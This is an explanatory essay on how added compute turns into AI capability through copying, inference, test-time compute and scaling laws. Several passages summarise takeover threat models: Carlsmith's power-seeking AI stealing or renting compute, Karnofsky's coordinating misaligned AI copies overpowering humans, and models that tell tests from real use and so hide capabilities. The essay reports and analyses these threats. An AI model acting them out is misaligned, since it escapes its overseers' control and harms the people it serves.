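# Scaling AI by adding compute: how more hardware becomes more capability, and who gains from it

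## The argument and its five premises

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips provide it, and it is measured either in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, the buildings that house these chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes this spending as a bet that computing power will continue to matter.

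Several writers on the risks of AI think that its dependence on hardware has a consequence beyond steady improvement. A finished AI system is software, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips can hold. A new capability could then go from one running system to millions in a short time. Whoever owned the most chips would gain the most power from it, and everyone else would get the same capability later, once it had become cheap. The evidence is much stronger for some steps of this argument than for others, so it is worth examining them separately.

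### Trained models and trained people

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run the model.

Training sets the network's weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the resources for building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage refines the network with narrower examples and with rewards for good outputs.

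Inference means running the trained model to get output from it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". The model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. Every token takes some compute, so inference costs money with each use, while the developer pays for a given training run once. A copy is one running instance of a trained model. An agent is a copy that has tools and a goal and works through many steps by itself.

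A hospital that wants a second cardiologist needs someone to go through medical school and years of practice, even though the first cardiologist has already done so. A company that wants a second copy of a trained model can load the same weights onto more chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws this contrast between copying a model and educating another expert, but cautions that copies still need hardware and that the number of copies is a poor measure of what the system can do. All the copies share the original's blind spots, so a hospital with a thousand of them does not have a thousand independent opinions.

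Operators can replace an AI system as quickly as they can copy it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an operator can delete one digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest version, whereas human reproduction takes nine months and produces a baby who knows nothing. Their paper is about machines that might have moral status, but they present exact reproduction as a basic feature of all computer software, and the point holds whether or not the software has experiences.

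### Four ways to use more hardware

A company that doubles its stock of chips could use them for a larger training run, which produces a new model with different and usually better weights. Most of the progress of the past decade came this way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over that period. A larger run takes time, but every copy of the resulting model benefits from it.

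The company could instead leave the weights unchanged and use more compute on each task, an approach called test-time compute. The model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers, and with more tokens it can break a hard problem into smaller ones. Bengio and colleagues find that recent improvements have come increasingly from test-time compute and from the second stage of training. By 2025, systems that worked this way had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. The extra tokens do not always help, since chains of thought can be repetitive or irrelevant.

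Alternatively, the company could run more copies. Twice as many chips can run roughly twice as many copies, which can work on separate tasks or share one. The company gains more from this when the work is easy to divide, as with a thousand customer enquiries, than when each step depends on the one before, as in a proof where each line depends on the previous line.

For work of that sort, the company would want faster copies, which finish the same steps in less time. Shulman and Bostrom expect spending on speed to bring nearly proportional gains at first, with each further gain costing more as hardware nears the limits of the technology. A fast copy also has to wait for slower processes. If a cell culture needs a week to grow, a model that thinks a hundred times as fast as a biologist will still wait a week for its result.

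All four use the same chips, so an operator who wants more of one has to give up some of another or buy more hardware. A training run takes weeks or months to produce a benefit, while the other three take effect as soon as the operator loads an existing model onto the chips.

### From Bostrom to Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over brains. One is duplicability, since the owner of a program can quickly make as many exact copies as the available hardware will hold. Another is size, since the skull and the body's energy supply limit a brain, while a computer can fill a warehouse. A third is speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a microprocessor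 runs about ten million times faster. This speed ratio compares components and does not show how fast a machine would think. Bostrom notes that the brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many at once, and that its total computing power still compared well with the computers of the time. His list describes what digital minds could do but does not estimate how many copies anyone could afford.

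In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) applies the idea to an AI system that seeks power in ways its designers did not intend. Extra compute would let such a system run many copies of itself, run them faster, or train new systems. But compute is one of eleven factors he lists that could help the system gain power, along with money, hacking skill, human labour and control of automated factories. He also cautions that compute may be hard to get, because the system would have to steal, buy, rent or manufacture it, many others might be competing for it, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Carlsmith includes the list partly to show that a system that seeks power may well fail to get it.

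In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems of roughly human ability could overpower people if there were enough of them. He estimated that the compute used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, includes the same ratio in a definition. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines "powerful AI" as a model that outdoes Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of instances on the resources that trained it. The instances can work separately or together, and they take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and other software may limit them. Amodei summarises this as "a country of geniuses in a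 datacenter". He assumes the millions of instances as part of the definition, and supports the number by saying that it matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Because he runs one of the companies that would own such a data centre, he knows more than most people about what the hardware can do, but he also has a commercial interest in this account of AI.

Over these twelve years, the argument changed from a point about software in general to a claim about chips that companies are now installing. In these passages, none of the four authors shows that a million copies would do anything close to a million times the useful work of one.

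### The five premises

Put together, and without the particular scenarios that each author had in mind, the argument comes to this:

1. Copying: a trained model runs wherever there is suitable hardware.
2. Returns: more compute yields more useful work.
3. Speed: people or systems can add or redirect compute faster than others notice or respond.
4. Concentration: the gain goes first to whoever controls the most compute.
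5. Diffusion: falling costs and copied weights pass the capability on to others.

The copying premise is the least controversial, but "wherever" applies to fewer places than it seems to, because copying a model requires its weights as well as hardware. A closed model's developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through an interface, so a rival with idle chips can't copy it. If the developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, the rival needs only the hardware.

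Most of the disagreement is about how much capability additional compute will produce. Genewein and colleagues divide the forecasting problem into how much compute there will be and how that compute will turn into capability, and they think only the first part is reasonably tractable. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the step before, even exponential growth in hardware produces slow progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. They consider a definitive answer impossible. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems do better on tests before release than in practical work, so a curve of test scores against compute may overstate how much more useful the systems become to an employer.

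The speed premise depends mainly on existing chips. New data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, but an owner can switch existing chips to a different job without building anything. *Futures with Digital Minds (2025)*, a collection of expert forecasts, lists moving compute from training to running copies as one possible cause of a sudden rise in the number of digital minds.

The premise about concentration depends on the premise about returns more than its place in the list suggests. A company with twice its rival's chips has a large advantage if output keeps pace with hardware, but only a slight one if returns diminish steeply. On this argument, anyone who thinks scaling is yielding less and less therefore has less reason to worry about who owns the data centres.

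Diffusion has the most regular trend behind it. Genewein and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If the trend holds, work that takes a billion dollars of compute today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Capability can also spread when someone publishes or steals a model's weights, or through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student usually remains somewhat weaker than the teacher. USCC reports that Anthropic and OpenAI claim Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

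### What would count as unexpected

Some versions of the argument hold that AI could become powerful unexpectedly. Here, "unexpectedly" means through a jump that was not visible beforehand in tests, prices or trends. Fast growth alone does not qualify, because after a decade in which the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, another fourfold increase should surprise nobody, however large its effects. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes a "fast" take-off, a very rapid rise from one level of AI capability to a much higher one, from a "discontinuous" take-off, which goes beyond what an extrapolation of the past would have predicted.

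Such a jump could escape notice in at least two ways. First, tests can miss a capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Second, even if tests work properly, most of them measure only what a single system can do on a task. If a company moves its chips from training to inference and goes from running ten thousand copies to ten million, those scores don't change, and if the copies work inside the company, market prices may not change either.

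### Concentration against diffusion

Of the last two premises, concentration gives the largest owner of compute an advantage and diffusion takes it away. Both can hold if diffusion comes later, and what matters then is how long the lead lasts and what the leader can do with it. A six-month lead in writing advertising copy would have little lasting effect, but the same lead in breaking into computer networks might let its owner secure a position that later competitors could not undo. Cheaper compute does not by itself determine whether the lead lasts, because the fall in costs that lets a small company afford last year's capability also lets the largest company buy more of this year's.

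Karnofsky considers a related objection, that wide access to AI would create a balance of power in which no one could bring down civilisation. He grants that this is a reasonable response to many horror stories, but says it does not help if the AI systems have goals different from ours and coordinate with each other, because the relevant comparison is then between all the AIs and all the humans. His answer relies on an assumption about motives that is not among the five premises, and without that assumption the objection remains serious.

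### Self-improvement and hostile goals

The five premises do not require AI systems that improve AI systems. Much writing on AI risk has assumed that a sudden rise in power would come from such self-improvement, with each generation speeding up the next, but the number of copies at work can increase greatly with fixed model weights and existing hardware. Carlsmith mentions such a case in a footnote as an example of a fast take-off without feedback loops, and he holds more generally that serious risks can arise even if AI progress is neither fast nor self-reinforcing. Self-improvement would still raise the stakes, since copies that found more efficient algorithms would make room for more copies on the same chips. Genewein and colleagues note that such a loop could in principle produce faster-than-exponential growth, but that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before it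 runs away.

The argument also doesn't require AI systems with goals of their own. Carlsmith and Karnofsky were both writing about systems that act against human interests, and Karnofsky assumes such systems exist in order to ask whether they could win. Amodei asks first what his imagined country of geniuses might do if it were hostile, and then what a dictator or a company could do with one that was perfectly obedient. The calculation of how many copies the chips can run is the same in both cases. If the systems are obedient, the power that compute brings goes to the people who give the instructions. If they are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their developers intended, that power could go to the systems themselves, and owning the data centre would no longer guarantee control of them.

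## Copying a trained model and counting the copies

Everyone in this debate agrees that a trained model can be copied by transferring a file. They disagree about how much of a worker's ability each copy has, and about how many copies the available chips can run at a useful speed. Published counts range from about a hundred thousand to several hundred million, or billions if the copies are of models that need less compute. The counts are based on different hardware, but much of the spread comes from different definitions of one worker.

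### What a copy has and what it lacks

Copies with the same weights have the same skills, the same knowledge from training and the same faults. What one copy learns while working does not automatically pass to the others, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a deployed language model can respond to new text without any change to its weights. If a copy spends a morning working out how a hospital's billing system behaves, it may handle the system well by noon because its findings are in the text it is working from. A copy started in the next office at noon lacks those findings. The software around the model can save notes for other copies, but somebody has to build that store and decide what goes into it, and every copy that reads the notes uses tokens and memory to do so.

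Copying a model's weights doesn't copy its permissions. A model can describe a bank transfer without being able to make one, and a copy with read-only access to a database can find a wrong entry but can't correct it. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki think evaluators should often assess the whole deployed system, including the model, its control software, memory, tools, credentials and surroundings. A company that goes from ten copies to ten thousand has the same skills in every copy on the first day, but it still has to decide what each one may read, change and spend, and copying the weights doesn't speed that up.

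### Chips, memory and power

A data centre loads one set of a model's weights onto a chip, or a group of linked chips, and uses it to serve many separate streams of work at once, which engineers call batching. The chips read the weights from memory once to write the next token in every stream. Each stream also needs its own working memory, called the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far. When forecasters speak of millions of copies, they usually mean millions of streams rather than millions of sets of weights.

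Dean (2025) shows with an example in *Compute Forecast* how flexible the number of copies is. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. The example uses a chip with 17.8 terabytes of fast memory, which Dean expects a leading company to have in 2027. A model with ten trillion weights would fill 5 terabytes, and Dean sets aside another 1.8 for miscellaneous uses, which leaves 11 for the KV caches. If the average stream has 20,000 tokens of preceding text, 440 streams would fit on the chip. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second.

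The operator could instead spread each set of weights over ten chips and serve only ten streams from it. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be thirty times as fast, but there would be only one 440th as many, so total output would fall almost fifteenfold. The operator can choose either arrangement, or something in between, with the same chips.

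Long tasks use up the memory faster. The research organisation Epoch AI has an index of how many agents a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request in the index's standard workload comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache. If the cache grows in proportion to the text, the chip in Dean's example would hold about 33 streams of that length, compared with 440 of the shorter ones.

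Since memory matters this much, a count based on arithmetic speed alone can be badly wrong. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used the index to compare all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to a year later. Their capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, but their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic only 2.6-fold. But when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the throughput that the index implied.

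Computing capacity also requires electricity. Analysts often measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's 15 million units needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or nearly 700 watts per unit. The total is roughly twice what New York City uses.

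### From tokens to workers

To compare copies with people, one can divide the output of the machines by the output that a person's day of work would take:

**number of workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one human workday**

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) applied this formula to OpenAI's GPT-5 in October 2025. OpenAI does not publish its token output, so they estimated it from the company's hardware and again from its usage.

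For the hardware estimate, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, with 44% of that capacity, or about 480,000, running models. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in inference, and Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's reached between 5% and 30% of it. That would give OpenAI about 10²⁵ FLOP a day for inference. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion of its weights per token, at two operations per weight, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

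The usage estimate starts from ChatGPT, which was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Businesses using OpenAI's programming interface (its API) add perhaps a quarter as much again, for a total of 20 trillion. Denain and colleagues blended the two estimates and got a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day. They point out that Google's models handled 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day, so their figure is at least plausible. But Google's number is for tokens processed, which probably includes text that the models read as well as text that they wrote, so the two figures agree less closely than they seem to.

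The denominator is harder to estimate, because people don't work in tokens. Epoch AI first counted human thought as if it were text. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers.

That result assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. To avoid this assumption, Denain and colleagues used data from METR, which tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the formula then gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

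Neither exchange rate holds for every kind of work. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, while METR's software tasks take it many more. So they combined the two approaches and arrived at a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. The abstract gives "tens of millions", which is well above the median in the text.

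Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. At nearly 700 watts per H100-equivalent, each would draw about 46 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. But they could do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, and Epoch AI says OpenAI could not have filled 7 million human jobs. The 19 trillion tokens also include those already used to answer ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI could have moved all 7 million workers to other tasks only by turning those users away.

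Where the model can do the job, its price matters at least as much as the number of copies. An hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. That difference gives employers a strong reason to switch, whether the true count is 2 million or 20 million.

Both parts of the formula may have changed since then. PitchBook's investor report *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) reports that Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, or about 100 trillion a day, roughly three times the rate in July 2025. It also reports that OpenAI was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its API alone, or over 21 trillion a day. These totals should not go straight into the formula, because they count tokens processed, and an agent may read the same long document many times.

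A day's work could also take more tokens than METR's tests suggest. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes watching whether AI systems can do a human workday's work with tokens in the low millions or low tens of millions. At 10 million tokens per workday, the 19 trillion tokens of 2025 would amount to 1.9 million workers. Developers can also make a model reason for longer on each task, which leaves less compute for running copies.

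### Other ways to count

An older method ignores tokens and divides the available compute by an estimate of what a human brain does, which Epoch AI takes to be 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for about 116,000 brains. That is about a sixtieth of the token method's 7 million. (Epoch AI describes the gap as about 500-fold, which does not follow from the numbers it gives.) Part of the gap arises because the brain method runs each brain around the clock, while the token method counts eight-hour days. With eight-hour days, the 116,000 becomes about 350,000.

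The remaining factor of twenty arises because the two methods use different estimates of the computation in a day's thinking. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a brain would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in eight hours. On Epoch AI's assumptions, GPT-5 uses between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to do a workday of METR's tasks. The brain's rate is very uncertain, and even a perfect measurement would show only how much computation a brain uses. A program could need much more or much less for the same job. For tasks that models already do, measuring the models makes more sense.

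The system Karnofsky had in mind in 2022 did not exist, so his calculation on Cold Takes uses figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run an AI system capable of transforming the world. Karnofsky imagines a system, built around 2036, that can do more or less anything a person can do from a computer, and assumes it takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The compute used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

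The result depends heavily on the compute needed to run a copy, which Cold Takes sets at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Changing only this figure to her central estimate reduces the 300 million copies to 30 million, though Karnofsky notes that using all her central assumptions, with a later date, would raise the count. The calculation also assumes that a chip does as many useful operations per second in inference as in training. Epoch AI puts utilization at 5% to 30% for inference, while Dean assumes 30% or 40% for training, which suggests that the same chips would run fewer copies. Karnofsky's broader point survives such corrections because it requires only that training take vastly more compute than running a copy, so that whoever has just trained such a system already has the hardware to run a huge number of copies.

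*AI 2027* includes a forecast for a much earlier date, the end of 2027. A leading AI company could by then use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, according to the summary of Dean's supplement. His detailed table gives lower figures for the last quarter of 2027, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. That is about 32 times human speed if people think at 10 words a second, as his summary implies. Dean makes this part of the forecast conditional on the scenario's rapid progress, including chips that AI systems help to design. He assumes superintelligence in his calculation, so the count is not evidence that such a system will exist.

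More recently, Epoch AI estimated the number of AI agents from the supply of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027 to calculate how many chips could be made. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. The estimate covers the whole industry, and slow construction of data centres could delay reaching it.

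| Estimate | Hardware | One worker or copy | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | OpenAI in 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens a day | about 80 million |
| Epoch AI, METR's tasks | OpenAI in 2025, 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain method | OpenAI in 2025, 10²⁵ FLOP a day | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, day and night | about 116,000 |
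| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | 10³⁰ FLOP, spent over a year | 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, day and night | about 300 million |
| Dean | 6% of a leading company's compute, late 2027 | one stream, 32 to 50 times human speed | 600,000 to 1 million |
| Li and Bye | AI chips that memory shipped in 2025–2027 allows | one agent on a frontier model | 33 to 171 million |

Some of the disagreement is about the amount of hardware. Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP, spread over a year, is about 270 times as much compute per day as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI. If he had started from OpenAI's 2025 hardware and kept his own figure for the compute each copy needs, he would have got a little over a million copies.

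The rest comes from the choice of unit. The 600,000 copies in Dean's table, at 430 tokens a second, would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, close to the 19 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate, which Epoch converted to 7 million workers. At 240,000 tokens per workday, Dean's fleet would count as 93 million workers. One forecaster can therefore count 600,000 copies where another counts 93 million workers, without either making an arithmetic error. The tokens would also differ in value, since Dean's would come from a far more capable system than GPT-5. Comparing these headline numbers requires knowing how fast each copy runs and what it can do.

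### What a headcount leaves out

Even if forecasters agreed on a unit, the number of copies would still be a poor measure of capability. Sienicki and Sienicki argue this without any experiment, but most of their argument follows from what a copy is. Useful work can depend on local information, special tools and permissions, and copying the weights doesn't copy any of these. If a hospital has given only ten copies access to patient records, ten thousand more without access would add little.

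A fault shared by every copy of a model matters more as the number of copies grows. Suppose a bookkeeping model misreads the date on one common type of invoice. If 10,000 firms use it, all of them can end up with the same error in their accounts, and a second copy checking the first copy's work may well miss it too. A human bookkeeper who misread the same dates would affect one firm's accounts, and bookkeepers at other firms would probably make different mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki add that deployments can share weaknesses through common data or infrastructure, and that the damage depends on the safeguards in each deployment.

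Repairs spread as easily as faults, however. If a developer corrects the date error in the weights, the next update corrects it for all 10,000 firms. Shared weights are therefore an advantage when the developer knows how to fix a fault, but a fault that nobody has noticed remains in every copy. Epoch AI argues that if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and share what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. That is a big assumption when the weights stay fixed while a copy works.

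It isn't clear what counts as one individual AI system. Shiller (2026) explains the difficulty in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which estimates how many AI systems might come to look like candidates for moral concern. Operators can move, clone or fork a system, so it can't be identified by the machine it runs on, and one machine may run several models. One model on one cluster of chips might be the virtual friend of a hundred people. Shiller would count a hundred individuals there, one for each relationship as the users see it. This makes sense for his purpose, but someone who wants to know how much work gets done would do better to measure the work directly.

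Shiller also doubts that compute will limit the number of digital minds. He expects the number to depend more on how many people want them and feel comfortable with them. He is writing about more than work, but the same caution applies to digital workers. The counts show how many the chips could run, and Li and Bye also ask, in the full title of their article, whether there is work for them.

The counts are most informative when compared with the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. The estimate of seven million copies is 700 times that number, and even the bottom of the interval, 400,000, is 40 times as many. If models became able to do most of what AI researchers do, a shortage of copies probably wouldn't hold them back, and that conclusion holds even with a large error in either half of the formula.

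The same count of 7 million equals only 0.14% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. Epoch AI thinks a workforce of this size could not drive explosive economic growth even if AI could fully replace human workers. The 33 to 171 million agents that Li and Bye expect the hardware of 2027 to support would equal 0.7% to 3.4% of that population, or up to about 10% if each agent worked three eight-hour shifts a day. That many copies would start to matter to whole economies, provided the models could by then do a large share of the work that people do.

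## More compute in training

What a million copies of a model can do depends on how good each copy is, and the oldest way to improve a model is a larger training run. Since 2020, researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls very regularly but very slowly as training compute grows.

### How scaling laws work

A language model in training gives every possible next token a probability. The usual measure of its error, the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 6 typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, which rises to about 1 in 20 at a loss of 3.

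Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss followed a power law. As long as the model has a suitable size and enough text to learn from,

**loss = (constant ÷ training compute)^0.05**

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end, but warned that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

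A developer with more compute can train a model with more weights or train it on more text. Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token, so the compute budget fixes the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, each to about 3.2 times its previous amount for the same tenfold increase. They attributed the earlier result partly to the use of very small models and partly to a training schedule that did not fit the length of each run.

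To test their rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests. It was also cheaper to run, which matters to a developer with many users.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the loss, in which N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

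**loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

The first term, E, is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since nobody can always know the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the training text grows, so a developer who increases only one soon gains very little. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, reconstructed part of the data and found that the published values for this formula fit it poorly. The equal-growth rule is better supported than those values, because Hoffmann and colleagues also reached it by two methods that don't use the formula.

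The floor, E, affects the arithmetic because only the loss above it can fall. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses of their own small models and got an exponent of 0.093. They give 0.154 for Hoffmann's experiments. With exponents in that range, ten times the compute removes 19% to 30% of the loss above the floor. Halving that loss takes roughly 90 to 1,700 times the compute, which is far less than a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions of data, since the slope can differ between ranges of experiments.

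### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that these curves show very poor returns. They look like steady progress on the usual charts because both axes are logarithmic. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, Kaplan's law means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed grew that fast. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord says that in any other field we would hope for a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once with a millionfold increase in compute, and that it would probably be "game over" by the time they needed to halve it twice more.

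Ord's arithmetic is right for Kaplan's law, but one divided by the loss is only one measure of accuracy. Another is the probability the model gives the right token, which rises about twentyfold when the loss halves from 6 to 3, because the loss is a logarithm. Neither measures what the model can do for its users.

A common argument for scaling is that small falls in loss have gone with large gains in ability. By Kaplan's exponent, 70 times the compute should cut the loss by only 19%. Yet GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which surprised many people who knew GPT-2. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, offers an explanation. A model first learns which letters are common and how to spell, and its error drops quickly. The patterns it still has to learn are rarer and harder. Suppose one model always picks the right pronoun for a woman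 named earlier in the sentence, while another guesses between "he" and "she". Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes about cause and effect, or about who is still alive in a story, change it even less. Removing the last small part of the error could therefore require much of what people mean by intelligence.

This explanation gives a reason to expect valuable gains from small improvements, but it doesn't predict what those gains will be. Gwern writes that he knows of nobody who forecast quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do, or who could say what a larger model would learn.

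Ord accepts much of this. He thinks AI's effects on the world may scale much better than the standard measures of quality, and that revenue could even grow faster than compute. In his view, progress per year has been impressive because companies had so much room to raise their spending, while progress per dollar is probably getting worse. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on the forum LessWrong, takes him to mean that progress will soon hit a wall unless AI speeds up research or someone finds a new way to scale. Ord's essay claims only that returns are poor but predictable.

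### What 809 models show

Test scores are closer than the loss to what users care about. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Developers had released these models between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's training compute from its weights and training tokens, and then fitted a regression:

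**log-odds of the score = b × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder**

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and they account for each further point being harder to gain near the top of the scale. The release period captures advances shared across the field. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to one model. The estimate of b was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%.

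Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half was unexplained. The developer explained 14% to 18%, or as much as 34% in some narrower samples. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences, based on a breakdown of two models' scores. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the first period, 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute, had the top score in the last, 84.6%. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

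The breakdown depends on applying the average slope of 0.79 to the largest models. Mertens and colleagues also split the major developers' models in half by compute, and found a slope of 1.10 for the lower half and 0.47 for the upper half. With a slope of 0.79, compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9 between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, more than the actual rise of 2.5. With a slope of 0.47, it would have raised them by 1.7, about two thirds of the actual rise. Compute would still be the largest factor, but better methods would matter more than the breakdown suggests.

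GPT-4.5's compute is also uncertain. OpenAI doesn't publish it, so the study uses an outside estimate, as it does for 15 other models. Without those 16, the top model is DeepSeek V3, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise in log-odds that its score puts at about 1.8. (The appendix prints a total of 2.5, which does not match the scores.)

Companies differ much more in how efficiently they build small models. Some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this efficiency may come from larger models. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of the "secret sauce", and a small model that learns from a larger one benefits from compute that isn't included in its own total.

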